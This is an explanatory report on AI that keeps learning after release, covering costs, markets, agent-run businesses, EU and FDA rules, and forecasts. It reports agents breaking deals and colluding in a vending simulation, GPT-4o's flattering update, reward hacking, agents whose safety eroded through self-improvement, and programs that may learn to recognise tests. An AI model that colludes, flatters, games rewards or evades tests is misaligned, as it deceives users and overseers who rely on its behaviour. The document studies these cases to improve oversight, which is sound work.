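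### Updates and tests

Cassano estimates that training on a token takes about three times as much computing as running the model over it. Composer's price for reading is $0.50 per million tokens, which suggests that training would cost $1.50. Self-distillation also needs the student to write answers, at $2.50 per million tokens, and the teacher to read them, at $0.50, which brings the total to $4.50. This is a rough estimate because retail prices include a profit and some methods go over the same experience many times.

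Sending out the new weights costs little by comparison. While training Composer 2, Cursor had to send a new one-terabyte checkpoint to clusters around the world every 5 to 15 minutes. Few weights changed at each step, so it could send a file about one-twentieth the size, usually in under a minute.

Testing can cost more than training. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* lists an average cost of $375.70 for one full run of GPT-6 Astra on 30 Android programming tasks. The table below combines that price with the training estimate for one update a month.

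| Learner | Tokens of experience a month | Training | One test run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's adapter | 100 million | $450 | $376 |
| One person's adapter | 2 million | $9 | $376 |
| One model pooling a million people | 2 trillion | $9 per person | 0.04 cents per person |

A firm would pay about $9,900 a year. If an hour of staff time costs $100, the learning has to save about 100 hours a year to pay for itself, which is plausible for an office of 20 lawyers. A person with a $20 monthly subscription could afford the training but not the test.

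A single test run is also too imprecise to detect a small gain. GPT-6 Astra solved 28% of the tasks, with a plausible range from 13.3% to 42%. Narrowing that range to plus or minus one point would take about 200 times as many tasks and cost about $75,000 at the same price per task. A developer with a million customers could spend that on every version for 7.5 cents per customer, so the cost of testing favors a pooled learner much more than the cost of storage does. Firms could spend less by testing a less expensive model on their own past work or by watching how employees react, as Cursor watches programmers' reactions. These methods would catch a serious decline but could miss a slow one.

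The firm would also pay to retrain the adapter each time the developer replaces the shared model. After three years at 100 million tokens a month, each retraining would cost about $16,000, unless the firm is willing to discard most of its records.

### Who gains from what users teach

Whether many providers could survive depends on who benefits when a product learns from a customer's use. *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) distinguishes two cases. In *across-user learning*, each customer's use improves the product for all customers. For example, Google Maps predicts traffic better as more drivers use it. In *within-user learning*, a customer's use improves the product only for that customer, as when a thermostat learns one household's habits.

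Their model has two firms with the same production costs, which compete on price over endlessly many periods. Firm *i*'s product is worth

sᵢ + fᵢ(min(Nᵢ, N̄ᵢ))

to a customer, where *sᵢ* is its value without any learning, *Nᵢ* is the number of periods in which the firm has sold the product, and *fᵢ* is its learning curve. Learning stops after N̄ᵢ periods. Customers and firms know all of this, and customers have the same tastes.

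With across-user learning, a firm that wins the market in one period gains a growing advantage and keeps winning. But the firm that starts ahead doesn't always win. Suppose the incumbent has finished learning and its product is worth $5 per period. An entrant's product is worth nothing at first but would be worth $8 after one period of sales. The entrant must sell at $5 below cost to win the first period, and can then charge $3 above cost in every later one. If each period's delay reduces the value of a profit by 10%, the later profits are worth

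0.9 × 3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = $27

today, so the entrant accepts the loss and takes the market. If its product would end up only 20 cents better than the incumbent's, the later profits would be worth $1.80, and the incumbent would keep every customer.

Within-user learning makes it harder to switch to a rival. A customer whose assistant has spent two years learning the office's habits would have to start again. Surprisingly, Hagiu and Wright find that the same firm wins under either kind of learning, but earns less when learning is within users. In that case, each customer benefits from keeping the rival strong, so the winner has to offer lower prices.

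One firm serves everybody in both of these cases because the customers are alike. Real customers differ and start at different times, and what a firm learns about one customer doesn't improve its product for anyone else. A new provider can therefore compete for every customer who hasn't yet settled with a rival. This suggests that within-user learning leaves room for many providers, though that conclusion goes beyond the model. How strongly such learning ties customers to a provider also depends on where the lessons are stored, because a customer could take a file of notes to a rival but usually not an adapter.

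Most assistants would probably combine the two kinds of learning, which gives a large provider another advantage. A customer who expects to be tied to one assistant will want the one that others will choose, because those customers' use will keep improving it. The provider that people expect to win may then win even if its product is worse.

One possible remedy is to force the leader to share its data, but Hagiu and Wright warn that firms expecting such a rule may offer customers smaller discounts from the start, since a lead would be worth less to them.

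### Has usage data given anyone a lasting lead?

The evidence for a lasting lead is mixed. Hagiu and Wright cite research that supports it in search, where results improved as a search engine gathered more data on earlier searches, and personal data was especially valuable. But in speech recognition, Oxera's *Data enabled learning policy implications* (2021) explains, better AI and public datasets had largely removed the advantage of having recordings of one's own customers.

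*Layered Data Layered Power* (2026) uses Google's search monopoly to argue that power now comes less from owning data than from controlling the loop that produces more data. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* argues that generative AI developers can buy training data or get it for free, so data doesn't currently keep new firms out. The two papers are partly about different kinds of data. A newcomer can buy text and code, but it can't buy the reactions of a rival's users to its own unreleased model.

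Cursor had millions of such reactions, but Composer 2.5 still scored slightly lower (63) on an independent index of coding agents than the leaders, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (65) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 (67), each tested in its developer's own coding tool. Composer 2.5 was much cheaper to use, so Cursor's data may have helped it compete on cost. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of usage data, because OpenAI and Anthropic also have users, and Cursor started with a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot had published.

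Cursor was able to start from another company's weights, which is evidence against a lasting lead. But usage data has so far contributed only a small part of what models can do, so this history may be a poor guide if learning from use becomes much more efficient.

### What limits the number of instances

Chips are the most direct limit, and those used for learning can't serve users at the same time. Cassano said Cursor had tens of thousands of processors, while the largest laboratories had millions. Cursor trained Composer 2 across four clusters in different parts of the world because large single clusters were hard to find, and it also used chips from its live service when few programmers were working. A million learners could likewise train overnight on the chips that serve their users, if those users were asleep at the same time.

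Power use depends heavily on how many users share a model. If each chip draws two kilowatts, including its cooling, the group of eight in the earlier example draws 16 kilowatts, or 160 watts for each of its 100 users. At that rate, a billion instances running at once would need 160 gigawatts, about a third of average US electricity use. A million private copies, each on its own group of chips, would need 16 gigawatts, as much as 100 million instances that share one model. Models that use only a small part of their weights for each token would need less.

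Money and local consent may limit new data center capacity before the technology does. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. An index of chip companies' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (December 2026). On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers. They sided against the industry on almost all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). None of this stops construction already under way, but it could make new capacity slower and more expensive to add.

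Customers also have limited budgets for AI. According to mimetiq's *the tokenmaxxing hangover*, Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI tokens in the first four months of the year, and its chief operating officer said the cost was harder to justify without a clear link to useful features. A program that learns might make the cost easier to justify by doing the same work with fewer tokens. But it could raise the bill, because the customer would also be paying for training and testing.

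### Can a program earn its keep?

A program could stop relying on its owner's money if it earned more than it cost to run and improve. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents, has tried this in simulated and real businesses.

In Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year, finding suppliers, setting prices, and dealing with refunds and failed deliveries. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in a competitive version, with rival machines on one street, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. The two figures aren't directly comparable because competition lowers prices.

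*Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that a typical run uses 60 to 100 million output tokens. The agent's instructions set the price at $100 per million, so running the agent costs $6,000 to $10,000. If the competition used a similar number of tokens and their cost was already deducted, Claude Opus 5's balance would just cover the $9,900 a year estimated above for monthly updates and tests. If the cost was not deducted, it would take more than half the balance.

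Claude Opus 5 also broke 11 agreements with its competitors, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). A program that learned from its profits would get better at this kind of behavior if the behavior kept making money.

Anthropic and Andon Labs put an agent called Claudius in charge of a real shop in Anthropic's office. It lost money at first, partly because employees talked it into discounts. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the shop rarely had a losing week. Anthropic had given Claudius newer models, a customer database, a display of what each item had cost, and a rule to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. People approved its purchases, stocked the shelves and rescued it from bad deals, including an illegal contract for onions. Anthropic doesn't say whether the profits covered the cost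 of running the models.

A shop with rent and staff is harder. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that in 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a San Francisco store with a $7,500 monthly lease. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the employees. People signed the lease and helped with permits, and Andon Labs formally employs and pays the staff, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an interview in which one employee said it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist.

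After five months the store had taken in about $20,000, and the bill for Luna's AI model was about the same, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). A little over $60,000 of the budget was left. Rent for five months comes to $37,500, so if the budget also paid the AI bill, almost none of the money spent could have gone to wages or stock. Andon Labs therefore probably pays some of the costs itself, which would make the real loss larger than the balance suggests.

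The newest test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, removed the costs of rent and staff. Three leading models each started five online businesses, and all 15 lost money. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that Andon Labs gave each business $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a payment system, web hosting and email.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
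|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

These losses leave out the cost of running the models. GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least on advertising, and it turned away paying customers. Claude Fable 5.2 may have come closer to a working business. It sold something to 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $940 more, nearly enough to cover its loss of $1,013, before subtracting the cost of filling the extra orders. Three days is also very little time for a new business to find customers.

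Some agents sell their work directly. In September 2026, an agent that described itself as 12 days old emailed a philosopher at Google DeepMind to ask for paid work to sustain its token budget. Bronsdon (2026), in *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’*, describes hiring such an agent to write an essay. At Composer's prices, $8 pays for about three million tokens of writing, far more than an essay needs. But Bronsdon was paying partly for the novelty, and an agent that depends on curiosity will have trouble finding many customers. Evaluators test whether models could copy themselves without permission, a risk that would matter more if a program could pay for its own computing.

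According to *Andon Labs lance Pion*, Andon Labs' vending machines were making money by late 2025, and its store and a café in Stockholm improved as new models came out. Those gains came largely from models that Anthropic and other developers trained, and from tools and rules that people added. None of these businesses has yet paid to train the model that runs it, so an agent could become profitable and still depend on someone else for its next improvement.

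## Would testing and law let constantly changing programs spread?

A safety test covers one saved version of a program, so its result becomes less reliable as the program keeps learning. European and American rules already let some programs change after approval if the developer describes the changes in advance. Those rules suit a program that learns within fixed limits better than one that selects what to learn. Checking a million separate programs would also cost far more than checking one.

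### How a test result expires

Oxford AIGI illustrates the problem with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, evaluators ask CodeBot to write malware, and it refuses. It then learns from programmers for six months. Those who object to a refusal usually have a legitimate reason, so CodeBot gradually learns to refuse less. It also learns attack methods from security researchers who discuss them at work. By then the evaluators' report no longer describes CodeBot accurately, although nobody attacked it or meant to change its behavior.

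This is a thought experiment, but the mechanism is plausible. The weights that make a model refuse harmful requests also store its other abilities, so new learning can overwrite the refusals, as in catastrophic forgetting. The computer scientist Yejin Choi gave a similar warning at Davos, Transformer reports. She said that machine learning students are taught never to mix training with testing, and that a model that keeps learning after release breaks this rule, so earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore".

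How long a test result stays valid depends on how often the program changes and how likely each change is to break something. Suppose each update has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking something the test had confirmed without anyone noticing. The chance that the result still holds after *n* updates is then 0.999ⁿ. With an update every five hours, as in Composer's live loop, that chance is 87% after a month and 17% after a year.

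The figure of one in 1,000 is invented. A yearly update is probably riskier than one made every five hours because it changes more, but a developer has time to test it thoroughly before releasing it.

### Drift that people have measured

The best-known real case is an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025. The update made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this reward and several other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

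Before its release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it first liked it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It released the update because of the users' reactions, although users' approval had also helped to cause the fault.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. People trained and released this update, so it was ordinary retraining rather than a live loop. A loop that releases a new checkpoint several times a day would leave even less time to consider a tester's hunch.

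Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for drift in programs that improve themselves. They use "misevolution" for self-improvement that leads to harmful results nobody intended. One coding agent, built on a model with 480 billion weights, worked through a set of software repairs three times and wrote down strategies. Another system spent 20 rounds searching for a better workflow, meaning the order in which it calls a model and combines the answers. The researchers then asked both for harmful code. The last column below shows the results after they added a short instruction, which told the coding agent to treat its notes only as references and the other system to pay attention to safety.

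| What the agent changed | Refusals before | Refusals after | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its notes | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Its workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The improved workflow produced three answers and picked the best. Although this looked harmless, the selection step tended to choose the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous one.

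Neither agent's weights changed, so an agent can drift even when its model is frozen, and a test of the model alone may not show how a product that keeps notes will behave. However, the researchers compared the first agent with and without its notes, so some of the drop may come from filling the context with any advice about finishing coding tasks.

Changing the weights also reduced safety. In a method called Absolute Zero, a model sets itself programming problems and learns by solving them. Shao and colleagues trained small models this way for 200 steps and tested their safety every ten steps. The share of safe answers tended to fall, although the practice problems contained nothing openly harmful. Extra safety training raised one model's share from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before the self-training.

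A simulated customer service agent declined much more suddenly. It saved a record of each conversation and the customer's rating, and its behavior stayed stable for 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and inferred that refunds earn high ratings. By round 60 its safety had fallen sharply. An inspector who tested it at round 50 would have approved it shortly before it became unsafe.

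In a larger test of the same weakness, the researchers themselves wrote misleading records of past experience for 40 cases from fields such as medicine and finance. Seven leading models of 2025 followed the records in 71.8% of cases on average, but never made the same choices without them. The test didn't measure how often ordinary work produces such records.

### When fast updates help

A company that can update a program quickly can also repair it quickly. OpenAI finished releasing the flattering version of its model on a Friday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it started returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Cursor likewise fixed Composer's reward hacks by changing the reward and letting the training loop continue.

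This works when a fault shows up soon and affects many people. If a fault in Composer took a month to appear, the loop could have built 144 more updates on top of it, and returning to the version before the fault would discard a month of learning. Millions of people were using the same ChatGPT weights, so complaints accumulated within days. If an adapter flatters 20 lawyers, they might never complain, since they may enjoy it.

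A fault in a pooled learner reaches every customer, but it is easier to notice. If each customer has a separate learner, most faults affect only that customer but may last much longer.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has specific rules for programs that learn after release, but only if they are *high-risk*. That category includes systems used in hiring, education and law enforcement, and safety components of products such as medical devices.

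Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers must reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect what it learns from later. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives the example of a hiring tool that is biased against some group. Fewer people from that group get jobs, and if the developer retrains the tool on those results, the bias grows.

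The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a developer to assess a high-risk system before selling it, and again after any *substantial modification*. CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains the term in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). A modification is substantial if the developer did not foresee it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes the purpose the system was assessed for.

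Changes that a system makes by learning are exempt from a new assessment if the developer determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the developer must also have assessed them at the start. For most uses outside biometrics, such as hiring, developers carry out the assessment without an outside inspector.

Suppose a shop's hiring tool retrains every year on the latest 12 months of applications. Its developer could describe that schedule in advance, along with a limit on how far accuracy may differ between men and women. As long as the tool stays within the limit, it can keep learning without a new assessment. If it starts evaluating videos of candidates, which nobody had planned, it probably needs one.

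This exemption fits step 2 on the scale of self-direction, where people design the loop and the loop makes the changes. It fits step 3 poorly, because the program decides for itself what to learn, and a developer could describe that in advance only by setting limits so broad that the assessment would be nearly worthless.

These high-risk rules do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A program that updates its weights every week but keeps the same design could arguably stay exempt for years.

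The rules on modification are harder to apply to general-purpose assistants. These rules depend on comparing a system with the version its developer assessed, and a general chatbot usually has no such version because it has no single purpose. CERRE describes a company whose personnel staff use a general chatbot to summarize CVs and compare candidates. It is unclear whether this makes the company the provider of a high-risk system. It is even less clear who is responsible if an agent takes up such work by itself.

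### Planned changes to medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar scheme for medical devices that contain AI. As the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains, a manufacturer can submit a plan together with the device. The plan has three parts:

1. The changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. How it will develop, test and release them.
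3. What effect it expects them to have.

If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again each time. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) says this may be especially useful for devices designed to evolve.

The main difference from the European rules for uses such as hiring is that a regulator reads the plan before the device goes on sale. That is a stronger check, but both schemes depend on the manufacturer foreseeing the changes. Under such a plan, a program that reads X-rays could learn from a new type of scanner but could not start recommending drugs.

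Even a planned change to one AI system can cause trouble in another. CERRE imagines a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first system's developer retrains it on newer patients, as planned, and its scores become more accurate. But the second system was tested on the old scores, so it may now miss patients who are getting worse, even though nobody has changed it. If both systems learned continually, each would keep changing the conditions the other works in, so they could differ from the ones it was tested in.

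### Could a million versions comply?

Many of these programs would not need to be assessed, because an assistant that plans holidays or corrects code is usually not classed as high-risk in Europe or as a medical device in the United States. For high-risk programs, the cost depends on whether one assessment can cover all the versions.

If one plan can cover every adapter, the developer writes it for the shared model and sets limits that all adapters must stay within. If each adapter needs its own assessment, and an assessment takes 100 hours of work at $100 an hour, a million of them cost $10 billion. Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if only the current customer will use the modified version.

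A customer that trains its copy beyond what the developer planned can also become the provider of a new system, with all of a provider's legal duties. CERRE points out that the Act doesn't appear to require the customer to tell the original developer, who may have no practical way to find out.

Even with a single plan, somebody has to check that each version stays within the limits. At the previous section's price of $376 for a full test run, testing a million programs every month would cost about $4.5 billion a year. An automatic check might cost $1 per program. If it wrongly flagged 1% of sound programs, it would produce about 10,000 false alarms a month. If each took $100 to investigate, the checks and investigations together would cost about $24 million a year, or $24 per program. Many customers could afford that, but a check this simple would miss more violations than the full test.

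Testing only a sample is cheaper still, but it gives little protection against rare faults. If a developer tests 300 programs chosen at random and none has a particular fault, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all its programs have that fault. In a million programs, that could still be almost 10,000. To be equally confident that fewer than ten had the fault, the developer would have to test about 260,000.

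CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the rules on substantial modification, which would suit its members. But it also suggests that the European Commission's AI Office consider periodically reviewing whether many minor updates together amount to a major one. For programs that learn every day, these reviews might matter more than the first assessment.

### Ways to supervise a changing program

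Oxford AIGI lists four possible remedies, none of them fully developed.

| Remedy | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Drift limits | Retest a program once it has moved a set distance from the tested version | Nobody has an agreed measure of distance |
| Update logs | Record what the program learned and when | A log explains a fault only after it has appeared |
| Protected components | Keep the parts responsible for safety fixed while the rest learns | The parts that learn can still change how the program behaves |
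| Repeated testing | Monitor the program for as long as people use it | It is expensive, and the program may learn to recognize tests |

A limit on how much a program's weights can change could miss serious harm. GPT-6 Astra's repair of a small model at MIT changed only about 0.016% of the weights, and a harmful change could be just as small. The limit should therefore apply to behavior, such as the share of dangerous requests that a program refuses.

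Shao and colleagues used logs to find the refund that had misled their service agent. Finding the cause of a mistake would be much harder in a loop like Composer's, where each update draws on billions of tokens. Bing Liu sees a similar problem in models with several learning systems, which Liu told Transformer can become very hard to control. After a failure, it may be unclear which system made the mistake.

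Protecting the weights is not enough either. The coding agent refused far fewer harmful requests after it had written its notes, even though its weights never changed. A separate filter that checks every output, and that the agent can't rewrite, would be harder to weaken this way, but it would catch only the dangers its designers had foreseen.

Repeated testing can miss problems, as it did with ChatGPT, because a test finds only what it measures. Developers can keep test conversations out of the training data, which makes it harder for a program to learn to recognize them. Oxford AIGI also hopes that researchers will monitor the mechanisms inside a model that produce refusals. If there were 50 such mechanisms, a developer could check each one after every update instead of trying thousands of prompts. But current methods for finding them rely on the model staying the same.

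The best arrangement available today probably combines an outside filter, a log, a quick test of behavior at every update and a full test at longer intervals. One developer could manage this for a pooled learner, but it would have to be almost entirely automatic for a million private ones.

### Limits on training with customers' data

Customers' contracts and privacy settings already prevent programs from learning from some of the work they do. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 leaves European data protection law in force, so a developer still needs a legal basis for using personal data even if its system satisfies the AI Act.

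That law also gives people the right, in some circumstances, to have a company erase their data. A company can easily erase data stored in a note, but data that has gone into a model's weights is harder to erase, and it is often unclear whether the weights still contain any personal data.

Separate learners are more expensive to test but easier to correct when someone withdraws permission. A firm with its own adapter could delete it and train a new one without the disputed records. At the prices used in the previous section, that would cost about $16,000 after three years of heavy use. A developer whose shared model had learned from a million people could not retrain the model for every request, so the developer would have to remove the records before training the next version.

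Privacy can also conflict with safety. A detailed update log is a second copy of what customers said and did. To check whether a hiring tool has become biased against an ethnic group, its developer may need to know candidates' ethnicity. The new regulation allows developers to use such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary.

### Models that stay inside the laboratory

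A developer may decide that its strongest model is too unsafe to release and keep it for internal use. The model then gets no experience from public use. Its developer could still train it on records from weaker public models, but those records contain few reactions to things that only the stronger model would do. This is why Cursor has to release each new checkpoint before it can take the next step.

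An internal model could also learn from the developer's own staff. Much of their work is AI research, so the model's experience would be narrow, and any improvement would come mostly through AI research rather than from jobs across the economy. The public might then get programs that learn from ordinary work but start from weaker models.

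## What do forecasters expect, and how have they done so far?

Published forecasts for AI that learns on the job as people do range from 2026 to 2045. Forecasters disagree about how hard the problem is and mean different things by "learning". Only one of the forecasts that give a date has reached it, and very few cover how many separate learners there would be.

### Forecasts made by January 2026

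In the June 2025 essay about his disappointing transcript tools, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. His example was an AI video editor that, after six months, would understand his taste and audience as well as a human editor would. He chose a distant date because he saw no obvious way to add continuous learning to a language model.

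Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research. In a reply on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he gave a 50% chance of the same kind of learning by the end of 2028. He argued that once AI could program better than any person, research would speed up so much that an invention people expected in 2032 would arrive within months.

Kokotajlo also expected a gradual change. Developers would add a round of *fine-tuning* (further training of a finished model) every week and later every day, using more and more data from real jobs. In his scenario, they do this clumsily in early 2027 and have something better by the middle of the year.

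Two forecasts came from Anthropic, whose staff may know of unpublished results but also have a product to sell. According to Transformer, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that some evidence suggested continual learning was easier than it seems. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thought the field was "three or four or five" big papers away from solving it. Amodei gave no date, and nobody can check Karpathy's count until people agree that the problem is solved and which papers solved it.

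Sutskever was much more cautious. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that a system that could learn as well as a human, and so become superhuman, was 5 to 20 years away (2030 to 2045). He expected the current approach to go some distance and then peter out, because nobody knows how to make models generalize as reliably as people.

Sutskever's example was a teenager who learns to drive in about ten hours. Nobody scores each attempt, but the teenager can sense how well the drive is going. Sutskever takes this as proof that a machine could learn that way too, though he acknowledges that human neurons may do more computing than researchers think. He said he had ideas about the missing principle but would not discuss them, so outsiders can't judge whether they justify his predicted dates.

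### Patel's picture of late 2027

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from June 2026, Patel described how learning from deployment might work by the end of 2027:

1. Training on tasks that a computer can check produces an agent that can get its bearings in an unfamiliar problem and try something else when it is stuck.
2. The agent works with a user for a week and keeps the whole week in its context.
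3. The user gives a thumbs up or a thumbs down.
4. After a thumbs up, the developer trains what the agent learned into the shared weights. The method could be self-distillation, practice in simulations that the model builds for itself, or something not yet invented.
5. The new version can handle work a little further from its original training, and the cycle repeats.

Patel suggests that by then AI would improve mainly through deployment. Users would find it smarter each time they used it, because it would have learned from their earlier sessions and everyone else's. He gives no probability for any of this.

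Cursor already did something similar for programmers with its live loop for Composer, usually getting feedback within an hour. Patel's version would cover many kinds of work, and the feedback would take much longer to arrive.

The second step looks the least certain. Amodei told Patel that a model trained on short contexts may do worse when it has to use long ones. Patel tentatively takes this as a hint that training on short tasks doesn't carry over well to long ones. If he is right, an agent may have learned too little by the end of its week to be useful for training the next version. Developers might then have to train on week-long tasks, which would be slow and expensive.

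### Forecasts since September 2026

In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three researchers why the world might still have no superintelligence in 2036. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, said the most likely reason was that models would excel on every benchmark but still fail in the real world, and that continual learning would remain unsolved, though he thought this unlikely.

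The others were John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, and Charlie O'Neill, who runs model training at Baseten. A Chinese news summary by 张, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, reports that all three expected developers to go from releasing new models every three months to releasing them weekly, then daily and eventually hourly, at which point continual learning would count as solved. Schulman also thought that within three or four years AI might surpass the best human experts at all work done on a computer.

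By November, several forecasters expected AI research to produce the missing ability to learn. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030 and possibly in 2027. He changed his mind because of AI's successes in mathematics and signs that it was taking over research work. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

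Kokotajlo argues in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) that AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027. He expects models' need for enormous amounts of data to "melt away" soon afterwards, leaving AIs that learn quickly from all sorts of experience. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives a 10% to 20% chance that within three years AI research will speed itself up as dramatically as Kokotajlo expects, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

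Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, told Patel there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He was speaking as a private citizen. According to the summary of Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), even a system trained entirely inside a data center could be too capable for people to control.

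Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project also moved their dates earlier. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, they now expect an AI that can take over AI research in 2027, and they see a 35% to 65% chance that one able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research arriving in 2027 at a little under half.

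### Which part of the question each forecast answers

| Forecast | Date | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Patel, June 2025 | Even odds by 2032 | Lasting improvement from use |
| Kokotajlo, June 2025 | Even odds by the end of 2028 | Lasting improvement from use |
| Amodei, August 2025 | None | Lasting improvement from use |
| Sutskever, November 2025 | 2030 to 2045 | Lasting improvement, and several competing learners |
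| Douglas, by January 2026 | 2026 | Lasting improvement from use |
| Karpathy, by January 2026 | After three to five big papers | Lasting improvement from use |
| Patel, June 2026 | Late 2027, with no probability | Lasting and continuing improvement, in a pooled learner |
| Schulman, Millidge and O'Neill, September 2026 | None for hourly releases | Lasting and continuing improvement |
| Patel, Kokotajlo and Christiano, November 2026 | From 2027 to 2030 | Superintelligence, mainly through AI research |

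The forecasts in the last row address a different question, because they could come true even if no program improved through the work people gave it.

Almost nobody has predicted when a population of separate learners will appear. Sutskever gave no separate date for the specialized AIs he expects. One reader of Patel's 2025 essay, who also gave no date, thought the obvious next step was to train a personal instance on its user's work, as people learn separately instead of in a "hivemind".

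Swarms of agents can run on frozen models, so forecasts about swarms are not necessarily forecasts about many learners, and they leave the number of lineages open. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* describes an incident at OpenAI in which 1,200 agents coordinated through a message board and sent more than 70,000 messages. It predicts that swarms will combine agents from different companies in the near future.

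### Was continual learning solved in 2026?

Douglas's forecast runs until December 31, 2026. Whether it has come true depends on what he meant by "solved".

| Meaning of "solved" | What existed by early December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Useful memory | ChatGPT's background process rewrites its notes about a user and keeps many of them up to date | Largely met |
| Shared weights updated from use | Cursor's live loop could release a new Composer checkpoint every five hours | Met in programming, with small published gains |
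| Open-ended learning by each instance | Short experiments, mostly on small models | Not met |

The prediction is weak under either of the two easier meanings, because ChatGPT's memory and Cursor Tab's live updates both existed before Transformer reported the prediction in January. Somebody who predicted a satisfying solution in 2026 presumably meant something more general.

By that stricter standard, the forecast has failed, unless a company releases something remarkable in the last weeks of the year or already has it in-house. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, published on November 24, Patel (2026) says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor", the same example he used to define the ability in 2025.

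Patel's own podcast shows how much the meaning matters. In a sponsor's message in September, he said that when his editor posts a rough cut, an agent called Grok Bot uses a file of his preferences to suggest edits. That agent learns from use by the first meaning, but a person still edits the video, and Patel didn't say in the message that the agent had become a better editor over six months. The message is also weak evidence of how well the file works, because it was an advertisement.

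In 2026, most personal assistants learned only through text files fed into the context, but Composer learned through changes to its weights. Pathways AI therefore goes too far in the other direction when it calls continual learning that year "entirely explicit", meaning that it consists of such text files.

Douglas also predicted that robotics would start working much faster than people expected. He gave no measure of what people expected, so this part is hard to score. In late November, Erdil was still predicting that robots would fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027.

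Kokotajlo's account of the intermediate stage looks better so far. He expected frequent fine-tuning on data from real jobs to begin in early 2027, and Cursor described a faster loop in March 2026. But Cursor's loop covered one product for programmers, while his scenario concerned general-purpose AI workers.

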